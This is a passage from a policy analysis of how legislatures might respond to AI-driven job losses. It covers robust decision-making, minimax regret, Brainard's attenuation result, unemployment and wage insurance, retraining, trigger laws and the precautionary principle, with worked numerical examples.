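Some legislators will also object that a driver in an open region could lose a job that an identical driver elsewhere keeps. If the state chooses the open regions by lot, everyone faces the same risk beforehand, but the results still differ. Manski notes that democracies generally insist on equal results under the law, but accept lotteries for tax audits, jury service and military drafts.

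If the legislature can afford support, using different policies in different regions does not reduce the largest regret in this example, which is 1 with support everywhere. Replacing support with plain permission in 1 percent of regions would reduce the regret by 0.01 if jobs grew but increase it by 0.05 if they shrank. Replacing it with a block in 1 percent of regions would reduce the regret by 0.01 if jobs shrank but increase it by 0.09 if they grew.

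### Testing policies against many scenarios

A table with two scenarios leaves out most of what economists disagree about. Analysts who use robust decision-making, the methods developed at RAND for decisions under deep uncertainty, start with the policies and look for conditions that would make each one fail. They usually proceed in four steps:

1. Agree on goals, list candidate policies, and list the facts and theories in dispute.
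2. Use a computer model to run every policy through a large number of scenarios.
3. Find which combinations of conditions make each policy miss its goals.
4. Revise the policies to deal with those conditions, and test them again.

The two-step product from earlier is simple enough to show this by hand. It originally took two hours of labour, and a machine cut the first step from one hour to 0.2. Suppose officials want to keep at least 1.8 hours of work in the industry but do not know the elasticity of demand or what the machine will cost. The table covers 16 scenarios. Each cell gives the hours worked if the government does nothing, followed by the hours worked with a tax of 0.12 on each unit made with the machine.

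| Cost of the machine per unit | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 / 1.48 | 2.00 / 1.82 | 2.58 / 2.24 | 3.33 / 2.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.43 / 1.38 | 1.71 / 1.58 | 2.05 / 1.81 | 2.45 / 2.08 |
| 0.4 | 1.34 / 1.29 | 1.50 / 1.40 | 1.68 / 1.50 | 1.88 / 1.62 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 / 2.00 | 1.26 / 2.00 | 1.30 / 2.00 | 1.33 / 2.00 |

Doing nothing meets the goal in 6 of the 16 scenarios. It fails whenever the machine costs 0.7 and whenever the elasticity is 0.5. The tax meets the goal in 9, because it makes the expensive machine cost more than the labour it replaces, so firms don't buy it. But the tax reduces hours in every scenario with a cheaper machine, and in one of them the reduction is large enough to miss the goal.

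Officials could therefore revise the policy so that the tax ends once the machine's price falls below 0.5. The revised tax meets the goal in 10 scenarios, and officials can apply it by tracking the machine's price without forecasting demand. In the other 6, the machine is cheap but customers do not buy enough extra output, so a further revision would have to help workers find jobs in other industries. The calculation leaves out those industries and how the government uses the tax revenue.

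For the whole economy, analysts would need a larger model. They could start with the one by Korinek and colleagues, but its three scenarios cover only three combinations of assumptions. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) points out, for example, that they leave out possible political obstacles. A robust decision analysis would test each policy under thousands of combinations. Analysts could set limits on unemployment, displaced workers' loss of earnings and lost output, then identify which policy stays within all three limits most often.

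### What counts as robust

A robust policy has to do acceptably well in every scenario, but analysts define "acceptably well" in different ways. Only support qualifies if it means a regret of no more than 2, while only blocking qualifies if it means never doing worse than today. Other analysts call a policy robust if it keeps later options open, or if it gives up a little performance in the expected case to be less sensitive to wrong assumptions.

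Critics can fairly say that the word sounds more objective than it is. A union and a trucking company could each choose a definition that favours the policy it prefers. This is less of a problem if legislators agree on the definition before they see the results, or if they see the results under several definitions.

### Applications to automation

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2025) applied robust decision-making to automation policy. The study tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of scenarios that varied in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how well tasks substitute for one another. It distinguished "horizontal" automation, which displaces human labour, from "vertical" automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. For every objective, the best packages all included strong incentives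 for vertical automation. Whether the government should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads on its own.

Sytsma suggests encouraging vertical automation and moderately restraining horizontal automation, particularly if the government wants to maintain growth while managing inequality. The study measured growth in income and inequality, not the number of jobs, so it can't show which policy best protects employment. Officials would also struggle to tell the two kinds of automation apart, and Sytsma calls for better ways to measure them. This problem affects the incentive for vertical automation less than the restraint on horizontal automation, because improving the software for a task that machines already do displaces few workers.

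Other work on AI and jobs uses the same idea without thousands of simulations. Carnegie Endowment (2026) looks for labour policies that hold up under the forecasts of three camps, which it calls patient, excited and alarmed, and identifies indicators that would help settle their disagreements. Partnership on AI's *planning for more than one future* describes a July 2026 meeting where 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations mapped two very different futures and looked for actions worth taking in either. Such a meeting can find policies that people with different expectations will accept, but it is less likely to find conditions that none of them thought of, which the simulations are meant to do.

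Analysts have less experience applying methods for decision-making under deep uncertainty to employment than to water supply and climate. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, report that decision-makers have been slow to use these methods and that the guidance is weighted towards water. *Multi-objective robust decision-making approach to a joint problem under deep uncertainty* (2026) deals with a military workforce, whose closed structure makes it a poor model of a national labour market.

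### When a policy's own effect is in doubt

A legislature that has chosen a tax still has to set the rate. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure how well a policy works should often use less of it. Suppose a legislature wants a tax on driverless miles to preserve 10,000 driving jobs, and each cent of tax preserves 1,000 jobs on average. If it were sure of that figure, it would set the tax at 10 cents. If the figure has a standard deviation of 500 jobs, and the harm from missing the target grows with the square of the miss, the best tax is

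10 × 1,000²/(1,000² + 500²) = 8 cents.

With a tax of 8 cents, the legislature expects to fall 2,000 jobs short of its target. But a larger tax magnifies any error about its effect, and at 10 cents the extra risk outweighs the benefit of aiming at the target. If each cent were as likely to eliminate 1,000 jobs as to preserve 1,000, the best tax would be zero.

In this calculation, only doubt about the tax's own effect lowers the rate. If the legislature is unsure whether the trucks threaten 5,000 jobs or 15,000, it should still aim at the average of 10,000, provided the number of threatened jobs is unrelated to how well the tax works. Brainard's result therefore doesn't justify a weak response just because the trucks' effect on jobs is unknown.

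The result can even reverse if the tax's effectiveness is connected to the number of jobs threatened. Suppose the trucks threaten either no jobs or 20,000, with equal probability, and each cent of tax preserves 500 jobs in the first case and 1,500 in the second. The averages are the same as before, but the best tax is now 12 cents, because the tax works best when it is most needed. *Policymaking under uncertainty*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues that uncertainty does not always call for caution, whether policymakers minimise expected losses or guard against the worst case. Brainard made the same point about his own result.

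Caution can also be self-defeating when people expect it. In *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (2020), Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver accept Brainard's advice for most policies but not for a central bank that sets interest rates. If businesses expect the bank to respond weakly to inflation, they expect more inflation, and the bank then has more to correct. According to a Banque de France summary, in the simplest case the bank ends up raising rates as much as a bolder bank would have, with inflation further from its target. The summary also cites Söderström (2002), who found that a central bank should act more aggressively if it doesn't know how long a burst of inflation will last.

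Automation policy could have a similar problem. If freight companies expect only a token tax, they may build depots for driverless trucks faster, which would leave the legislature with more displaced drivers to help later. Support for drivers is less likely to cause this, because a larger payment to drivers after a layoff gives companies little reason to hurry.

### Can the legislature avoid probabilities altogether?

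Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that a person can always assign at least a rough probability. A legislator who thinks there is a 95 percent chance that jobs will grow should value plain permission at 9.2 and support at 8.5. Following minimax regret would mean ignoring that judgement.

The objection is right about one legislator, but it leaves open whose probability a divided legislature should use. The possible waste is also small here, because whatever the true probability, the expected value of support is at most 1 below the best policy's. The shortfall could be as large as 6 for plain permission and 10 for blocking.

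A legislature can also limit its use of probabilities to questions where people agree on them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 published climate-economy model structures. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each structure but assigns no probabilities to the structures, and it compares policies by their largest regret. The robust choice was to cut emissions faster. For trucks, analysts could average over wage estimates that nobody disputes and keep the rival theories of freight demand separate.

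A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change how the existing ones rank. Suppose someone proposes a large public hiring programme that would yield −3 if jobs grew and 10 if they shrank. The best payoff if jobs shrank would then be 10, and the largest regret would be 16 for allowing the trucks, 10 for blocking them, 11 for support and 13 for the programme. A legislator who follows the rule would now block the trucks, although the payoffs from blocking and support have not changed and nobody has chosen the programme. A union that wanted a ban could therefore propose the programme just to get the trucks blocked.

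Defenders of minimax regret can answer that a genuine new option does change how much better the legislature could have done. That is fair if the state could carry out the new option, so legislators should exclude any it could not. They can also check policies against fixed standards, such as a maximum unemployment rate, which don't depend on the other options. But when officials can't even list the options or possible outcomes, as Nordström fears with AI in public services, no rule for choosing from a payoff table is enough.

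The choice of scenarios can also decide the answer. In the 16-scenario table, the permanent tax met the goal in 9 scenarios and doing nothing met it in 6. Without the row for the most expensive machine, the tax meets it in only 5, while doing nothing still meets it in 6. Counting scenarios amounts to giving them equal probabilities. Minimax regret doesn't count scenarios, but it is very sensitive to extreme ones. If someone adds a collapse in employment, in which allowing the trucks yields −50, support −30 and blocking 0, the rule again favours blocking, however unlikely the collapse is.

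Analysts can work out how likely the extreme scenario would have to be to change the decision. If the two original scenarios are otherwise equally likely, support beats blocking unless the chance of a collapse is above about 12 percent. Legislators who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is well below 12 percent, or they may find that this is the point they disagree on.

The payoffs matter at least as much as the rule. The example assumes support is cheap and works well. Suppose instead it yields 7 if jobs grow and −4 if they shrink. Support then has the highest expected value only if the chance of growth is between about 36 and 40 percent. Its largest regret is 4, so a legislature that follows minimax regret would do slightly better to open 62.5 percent of the regions and provide no support.

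## Which policies help whether jobs grow or shrink?

Programmes for displaced workers differ in cost and effectiveness. Proposals for dealing with AI often include four of them: wider unemployment insurance, wage insurance, retraining, and better data on jobs and layoffs. A legislature can ask how each would perform if AI's effect on jobs turns out to be small, disruptive but temporary, or large and lasting.

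### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance pays laid-off workers part of their old wage for a limited time, usually up to about six months in the United States. Officials don't have to decide which technology, if any, eliminated the job. A driver replaced by a driverless truck gets the same benefit as one whose employer goes bankrupt. Total spending rises and falls with the number of people out of work.

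If AI eliminates few jobs, longer unemployment benefits could still do some harm by delaying people's return to work. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite research in which unemployed people searched harder, and became willing to accept lower pay, as their benefits ran out. A permanent extension would postpone that effort. But when jobs are scarce, a person who searches harder usually gets a job that someone else would have filled. Dynan and colleagues also cite a study that finds benefits should be higher at such times.

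In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026), which has its own interest in how governments respond, cites studies that found longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage job search during the Great Recession or the pandemic. It also cites a study that found households cut their spending sharply when benefits ended. The evidence therefore favours extending benefits during downturns over making them permanently longer.

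The present unemployment insurance system misses some of the people AI seems likely to hurt. It excludes many people who work through apps, as Frazier (2024) notes in *AI Will Displace American Workers*. It also does nothing for young people who haven't yet been hired. Because payments are capped, better-paid workers get a smaller share of their old wage. If a state pays half the old wage up to $500 a week, a warehouse worker who earned $800 a week gets $400, or half, but a programmer who earned $2,500 gets $500, or a fifth.

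Even a well-designed extension of unemployment benefits helps little if the state can't pay it on time. According to Anthropic, many states still handle claims on old computer systems. During the pandemic, they took months to set up emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments. Replacing those systems would be worthwhile even if AI eliminated no jobs, because the next recession will bring another surge of claims.

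Longer unemployment benefits help most when the disruption is temporary. If the lost jobs never come back and no new ones replace them, extending benefits from 26 to 52 weeks only delays the loss of income by half a year.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job that pays less than the old one. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers displaced by trade. Workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference for up to two years. According to the Century Foundation, an American research institute, total payments could not exceed $10,000 and the new salary could not exceed $50,000.

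Suppose a driver went from a job paying $50,000 to one paying $36,000. Half the difference is $7,000 a year, or $14,000 over two years, but the cap would have reduced the total to $10,000. A programmer who went from $120,000 to $70,000 would have lost far more but received nothing. A scheme for AI would need higher limits to reach office workers.

The best evidence comes from Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. They linked the programme's records to census data on the jobs and pay of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Workers qualified only from the age of 50, so the researchers compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which would distort the comparison, so they subtracted the difference they found at the same age among workers at firms whose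 claims for trade assistance the government had rejected.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the two years after the layoff. That advantage had disappeared by the end of the fourth year, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who had earned an average of $68,630. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner, since eligible workers spent nearly four months less out of work over the four years. They did not find better jobs and were no more likely to change industry.

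Hyman and colleagues also estimate that the government gained more from extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits than it spent on wage insurance. If a wider scheme paid for itself in the same way, it would hardly face the usual objection that preparing for a disruption that may never come wastes money.

Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to AI. It measures the effect on people who lost a job at about 50, not on 25-year-old programmers. The gains are smaller, though still substantial, without the correction for rejected claims. The younger workers in the comparison also had to enrol in training to get extended unemployment benefits, which may have kept some of them out of work for longer. Hyman and colleagues simulated different levels of unemployment benefit and concluded that this did not explain their results. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*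 (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of workers in Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and the programme's training may have similar long-term effects.

Schemes abroad did less well. A Canadian trial covered 75 percent of the difference for two years, but only for people who found full-time work within 26 weeks. Few people used it, and its effects were modest. Germany covered 50 percent in the first year and 30 percent in the second for workers aged 50 or over, who had to apply before starting the new job. Few people used that scheme either. Hyman and colleagues blame the low use on these conditions, which a better scheme could drop. But the main obstacle in Canada was that people couldn't find suitable full-time work in time, and redesigning the scheme wouldn't solve that in an economy with too few jobs.

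This is also the main doubt about expanding the American scheme. Suppose 100 displaced workers are looking for 80 jobs. Insuring ten of them may help those ten find work sooner, partly at the expense of the other 90. Insuring all 100 would mostly affect how quickly employers fill the 80 jobs, unless workers' willingness to accept lower pay leads employers to create more. Hyman and colleagues found similar effects in places with high and low unemployment, so the insurance can work in a weak local economy. They acknowledge that covering a much larger share of displaced workers might have different effects.

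It is also hard to decide who should be eligible, because officials often can't tell whether AI eliminated a job. Dynan and colleagues also doubt that it would be fair to help only people who lost work to AI. They suggest basing eligibility on signs that a worker's trouble goes beyond ordinary turnover, such as a mass layoff, a shrinking occupation or a large fall in pay. A displaced driver could meet all three tests without having to prove that software caused the job loss. The federal scheme for workers who lose jobs to trade now covers only people laid off by 30 June 2022, because its authorisation lapsed.

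### Retraining

As a share of GDP, American public spending on training and employment services is less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies, according to Dynan and colleagues. They attribute this partly to long-standing doubts about whether training works. The reviews they cite find that American government programmes have a mixed record and have rarely produced large, lasting gains in earnings.

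Programmes built around a particular industry do better. They choose a field in which local employers are hiring, screen applicants, teach skills for specific jobs and help trainees with problems that might make them drop out. A review by Katz and colleagues found that such programmes produce substantial and lasting gains, mainly by moving people into better-paid jobs. Because the programmes select their trainees, the same courses might help rejected applicants less.

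Evidence on training for workers displaced by trade is mixed. A 2022 study by Hyman found that the federal programme raised participants' earnings and employment over the following decade, although the annual gain in earnings shrank over time. Hyman suspects it shrank because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites a 2012 evaluation as proof that the programme was ineffective and costly. The evaluators could not assign workers to training at random, because every approved worker was entitled to help. They instead matched participants with similar workers, so participants may have had worse prospects from the start in ways the records did not show.

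Training takes time to pay off, which makes it riskier when technology changes quickly. Suppose a displaced driver could take a job at $36,000 but instead spends a year training without pay, and then earns $45,000. The extra $9,000 a year takes four years to make up for the $36,000 in lost wages. If software takes over the new job after two years, the driver has lost $18,000 by training, even if the course was free. Frazier gives the example of a designer of two-dimensional video games who learns to make three-dimensional ones, and then AI learns the same skill a few months or years later.

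Short courses tied to current vacancies reduce this risk, because trainees need less time to recover what they gave up. These courses are worth funding if AI's effect is small, since some employers will be short of workers anyway. In a temporary disruption, they can help workers move to growing trades sooner. But they can't create vacancies, so if 50 people train as electricians in a town with work for ten more, even a good course will leave 40 needing another job.

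### Better data on jobs and layoffs

American employers attributed more than 100,000 layoffs to AI in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*. Employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so this is less than 2 percent of the total for those six months. The count may be too high if some firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway after overhiring during the pandemic, a practice known as AI-washing, or too low if others don't mention AI because they fear bad publicity.

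Several state bills, and a bipartisan bill in Congress called the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require firms to disclose layoffs related to AI. Disclosure would produce more complete figures, but firms would still decide which layoffs to attribute to AI. If a legislature later taxed those layoffs, firms would have a reason to blame something else. Data that leave less room for interpretation, such as the number of people in each occupation, their hours and the number of vacancies, would be more useful. Anthropic recommends that AI developers and employers report how much they use AI, and that a small government unit track its effects by industry.

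Layoff reports also miss people firms never hire. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but said the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found among young workers had widened to 19 percent. *Policy Options for Addressing AI's Impact on Employment* (Epstein and Fagan, 2026) sets out four scenarios for programmers and recommends early-warning indicators that would prompt larger programmes. Entry-level vacancies would be an obvious indicator to use.

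The truck payoffs from the previous chapter show the possible value of better forecasts. At even odds, allowing the trucks is worth 2 on average. A legislature that knew which way jobs would go could allow them only in the good case, for an average of 5, so perfect knowledge would be worth 3. If the legislature can also support drivers, allowing the trucks with that support is worth 4 at even odds, and perfect knowledge adds only 1. Data that improve forecasts matter most to a legislature with no robust policy to fall back on. Data also help officials run such a policy, for example by showing which trades are shrinking.

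### Insurance for temporary losses, income for lasting ones

Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training are designed for an economy in which most people find work again. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) proposes one programme for that case and another in case they don't. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would give workers displaced by AI retraining, wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits. The second, the Digital Dividend, would pay everyone a small amount of cash, financed by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became scarce across the economy, the government could increase the dividend until it provided a substantial income.

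The tiers differ because they address different problems. In a temporary disruption, the government wants to protect people's income while encouraging them to move to new jobs. If there are permanently too few jobs, encouraging people to move achieves little, and a time limit on support does harm. Marinescu notes that the fear of discouraging work, which research suggests is often exaggerated, also matters less when there is little work available.

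The two tiers also need different sources of money. Suppose a tax on wages pays every unemployed person half the average wage. If a share u of the workforce is unemployed, the other 1 − u must pay a tax rate of 0.5u/(1 − u):

| Unemployment | Tax on wages needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 33.3% |

At 10 percent unemployment, the tax would be high but manageable, and a government that expected a recovery could borrow to spread the cost. At 40 percent, a shrinking group of workers would pay a third of their wages on top of all other taxes, and employers would have a stronger reason to replace them. Insurance depends on people who keep their jobs paying for those who lose them, so it fails when too many lose them.

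The country as a whole might still be able to afford an income guarantee. In the most extreme of four scenarios by Dynan and colleagues, AI raises GDP by 35 percent after three decades, but all the extra income goes to people who own capital. They assume that this income is taxed at an average rate of 15 percent, which leaves federal debt lower than current projections by 49 percent of GDP. In a version where well-paid workers share the gains and the average rate is 25.9 percent, debt is lower by 94 percent of GDP. If jobs were lost permanently, the main difficulty would be the tax system's reliance on wages rather than a lack of income to tax.

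Marinescu's dividend draws on the digital sector for this reason. Paying each of about 270 million American adults $100 a month would cost $324 billion a year and replace very little of a lost wage. Paying $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year. If AI's effect turns out to be modest, a small dividend would be an expensive way to prepare, since most of the money would go to people who have lost nothing. Its main advantage is that the government would already have a way to pay everyone. A legislature could get much of that advantage by building and testing the payment system without starting regular payments.

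Cash would not replace everything people get from a job. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots could do almost any job better and more cheaply than people. Two thirds thought this would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. To provide income in such a world, 39 percent preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent a monthly payment to every adult. An income guarantee would prevent poverty, but a legislature may also have to consider public jobs.

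### Laws that take effect at a trigger

A legislature can pass the larger programme now and have it take effect only if it becomes necessary. Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposed such laws in *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, published in the Financial Times, and at greater length in *Adaptive AI Laws*. Each policy would have a trigger, a measured threshold at which it takes effect. One set of laws would provide extra unemployment benefits and raise taxes on the rich if job losses mounted, while another would improve sick leave and cut subsidies to companies if jobs grew.

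Skladany argues that trigger laws would let legislators act before a crisis, make them think through several futures, and give AI companies advance notice of how the law will change. American states already have trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control. Skladany also says that legislators could amend such laws whenever circumstances changed. That flexibility is useful, but it makes the law less predictable, since a company that dislikes a trigger can lobby to change it as the threshold approaches.

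Measurement is a harder problem. Suppose a law extends unemployment benefits from 26 to 52 weeks when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. The economist Claudia Sahm devised this test to detect recessions early enough for automatic payments to help. The table compares it with a fixed threshold, which is met when the same average reaches 5.5 percent. Unemployment starts at 4 percent in every case.

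| What happens to unemployment | Rise of 0.5 points | Level of 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| It rises by 0.1 points a month | Month 6 | Month 16 |
| It rises by 0.04 points a month | Never | Month 39 |
| It reaches 4.8% in four months, then falls back | Month 4 | Never |
| It barely changes because displaced workers stop looking | Never | Never |

In the first case, someone who loses a job at the start of January uses up 26 weeks of benefits at the end of June. The June figures meet the test, but the government doesn't publish them until July. Even if the state's computers can extend payments at once, the money arrives only just in time. With the fixed level, the first people laid off would have gone without benefits for most of a year.

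The second case, a slow and lasting loss of jobs, is more worrying for AI. Unemployment reaches 6.4 percent after five years, but the test, which was designed to catch sudden recessions, never detects the rise because the average is never more than 0.48 points above its lowest value in the previous year.

The third case is a false alarm. Sahm's test gave one in the summer of 2024. Unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work, and no recession followed. Requiring a rise of 1 percentage point would prevent many false alarms, but in the first case it would delay help from month 6 to month 11.

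In the fourth case, the unemployment rate fails as a trigger because it counts only people looking for work. Suppose a town has 620 people in its workforce and 25 of them are unemployed, a rate of 4 percent. If 40 of the employed people lose their jobs and give up looking, the workforce shrinks to 580 and the rate rises only to 4.3 percent. In the extreme scenario by Dynan and colleagues, the share of adults in the workforce falls by 4 percentage points while the unemployment rate rises by only 2. A trigger for lasting job losses should therefore use the share of adults who have jobs, adjusted for the ageing of the population.

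No threshold of this kind can separate job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession. Suppose a recession puts 2 million people out of work, and employers later replace 500,000 of them with software instead of rehiring. All 2 million look alike in the monthly figures until hiring recovers and the 500,000 remain unemployed. The two causes may also coincide. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses related to automation occur in the first year of recessions.

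If an ordinary recession sets off a trigger meant to detect job losses from AI, the harm depends on which policy the trigger starts. Longer unemployment benefits help people whatever caused the job losses, so a false alarm wastes little. A tax on AI or a permanent income guarantee would be a costly response to an ordinary recession. A legislature could use a quick test for benefits and a slower one for anything permanent. The slower test could require that employment remain well below its earlier level two years after the economy starts growing again.

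Skladany's sliding scales would also make errors less harmful. The law might add two weeks of benefits for each 0.1-point rise in unemployment instead of adding 26 weeks all at once. An error of 0.1 points would then change each person's benefits by two weeks, whereas with a single threshold it could change them by 26 weeks.

Anthropic's framework sets triggers for a range of policies. At about 5 percent unemployment, it recommends wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for every American. At about 10 percent, it supports longer unemployment benefits and rules that slow the displacement of workers. If unemployment rises above its historical highs, the framework considers new taxes and a basic income. Anthropic intends unemployment to be the main signal, but also wants officials to watch wages and workforce participation. Officials would need these other measures because,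 in the "substantial" scenario by Korinek and colleagues, unemployment stays below 5 percent even as office and professional jobs disappear.

At Partnership on AI's July 2026 workshop, some groups proposed triggers for wider unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only when a crisis forced them to. American experience partly supports both views. In 1970 Congress created a programme that automatically extends benefits in states with high unemployment, so such laws can pass and last. But its triggers often take effect late and unevenly, according to Anthropic, and Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions.

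### Proposals and laws in 2026

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed the July call to steer AI announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. The statement is four sentences long (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026) and recommends no particular programme. Among the signers, Acemoglu wants to redirect the technology itself, while Korinek stresses preparing institutions because AI may give societies only a few years to adapt. Their agreement is good evidence that many experts think waiting is dangerous, but it doesn't help a legislature choose between wage insurance and a tax.

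Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (June 2026) sorts policy options into four groups. Brakes slow automation to give people time to adjust. Steers encourage employers to use AI in ways that improve jobs, and workers to enter less vulnerable occupations. Buffers, such as unemployment insurance and retraining, reduce the harm to people who lose out. Shifts would change the role of work, for example through a shorter working week or public ownership of some of the wealth that AI creates. The report argues for combining all four because they address different problems over different periods.

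Later in the year, Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argued for targeted and adaptive policy over sweeping intervention, because AI's effects will be uneven. Targeting saves money if officials can find the people who need help. They can do that more reliably by looking for falling employment or pay in a trade or town than by asking whether AI was the cause. In November, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research institute, argued that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That argument is convincing for programmes that also help people who lose jobs for other reasons, but less so for expensive ones that only large job losses would justify.

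The workshop's participants considered a slow future and a fast one. In discussions about the United States, they relatively strongly supported wider and more generous unemployment insurance, training through community colleges and apprenticeships, more collective bargaining, and public services that don't depend on having a job. American participants generally favoured training in both futures. Participants in the global discussions were more likely to think training would be useful mainly in the slow future, and preferred public investment and social protection in the fast one. Participants also disagreed about which taxes should pay for the programmes and whether the government should own shares in AI companies. Many feared that none of the policies discussed would be enough in the fast future.

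Most of the laws that states have passed limit the use of AI to replace people in particular occupations. In 2025, Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California has defined community college faculty as human, and since 2024 a politically diverse group of states has followed California in requiring human judgement in some sensitive decisions, such as those about health insurance. Many of these laws aim at least partly to protect patients, students or consumers. As of June, bills to protect truck drivers and journalists, to tax firms that replace workers, to require reports of AI layoffs or to create a right to retraining were still proposals. New York's governor had set up a commission to recommend ways to protect workers.

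So legislatures have done the most on policies that stop particular uses of AI, and the least on policies that help whether jobs grow or shrink. The reason is probably political, since therapists can see what a ban on AI therapists protects, whereas few voters will notice a better computer system for unemployment claims until they need it.

### How far each policy holds up

| Policy | Small effect on jobs | Disruptive but temporary | Large and lasting |
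|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits that lengthen when jobs are scarce | Cost little, because they rarely lengthen | Replace income until hiring recovers | Run out, or become too expensive for a tax on wages |
| Wage insurance | Helps people who take pay cuts and may pay for itself | Speeds up the return to work if employers are hiring | Pays nothing to people who find no job |
| Training tied to vacancies | Fills shortages | Helps people move, if the new skills last | Helps few, because there are too few vacancies |
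| Better data | Can show that larger programmes are unnecessary | Show which trades and places need help | Can show that the loss is not ending |
| Small universal payment | Mostly goes to people who lost nothing | Replaces little of a lost wage | Can grow into an income guarantee |

Better data and modern systems for paying benefits come closest to being useful whether jobs grow or shrink. They cost little compared with the programmes they support, and no other response to a large disruption would work well without them. But they do not themselves provide income to people who lose their jobs.

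Automatic extensions of unemployment benefits work well whether the effect on jobs is small or as large as a severe recession. In the simple calculation above, a tax on wages can fund them at 10 percent unemployment but becomes hard to sustain at around 20 percent, or at a lower level if few people expect a recovery. Wage insurance has the best evidence of the three programmes that help workers directly, but that evidence applies only where there are jobs to return to. Nearly all of it concerns people of about 50, so a legislature could open a new scheme to all ages in some regions first and measure the results. Training is worth funding on a smaller scale, through programmes that employers help design.

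None of these policies would still work if the number of jobs fell greatly and permanently. A legislature can prepare for that case by setting up a way to pay everyone, deciding which taxes would replace those on wages, and choosing a slow trigger for the payments based on the share of adults in work. It need not start the payments while most displaced workers are still finding jobs.

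## Why is precaution different in safety regulation?

Safety regulators often restrict a product before anyone has proved it dangerous. A legislator who wants to protect truck drivers' jobs could likewise propose keeping driverless trucks off the road until someone shows that they won't reduce employment. The usual basis for such caution is the precautionary principle, but people use that name for several rules, and the stricter ones have problems even in safety regulation.

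### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It states that when something threatens serious or irreversible damage to the environment, governments should not put off cost-effective measures just because the science is not yet certain. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but a government still has to judge whether the threat is serious and whether the measure is worth its cost.

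Strong versions of the precautionary principle also cover lesser threats and reverse the burden of proof, as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains. One example is the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) quotes the declaration's rule that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof." In *Precautions & nature* (2008), Sunstein counts at least twenty definitions of the principle and thinks no reasonable person could object to the weakest.

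The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials to act without proof of harm, but only after scientists have identified a possible danger to the environment or to human, animal or plant health and evaluated the evidence as fully as they can. Any measure must be proportionate, treat similar cases alike and change as the science develops. Officials must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. They may decide to fund research or to do nothing.

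The Commission allows officials to make a producer prove that a product is safe, but not as a general rule. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, European consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. The Commission also warns that governments could use precaution to disguise protectionism, a particular risk when a precautionary rule also protects domestic jobs.

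### Why the strong version forbids every option

Sunstein's main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that "it leads in no direction at all." Suppose an agency must decide whether to approve a heart medicine. Side effects may kill some patients if the agency approves it, but others may die of the disease it would have treated if the agency waits for more evidence. An agency that must avoid every step that might cause deaths can neither approve the medicine nor wait.

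Sunstein thinks people overlook the harm precaution can do partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain. Patients who might die from a new medicine therefore get more attention than patients it might save. Legislators could make the same mistake about driverless trucks by worrying about drivers who lose their jobs and overlooking people warehouses would have hired.

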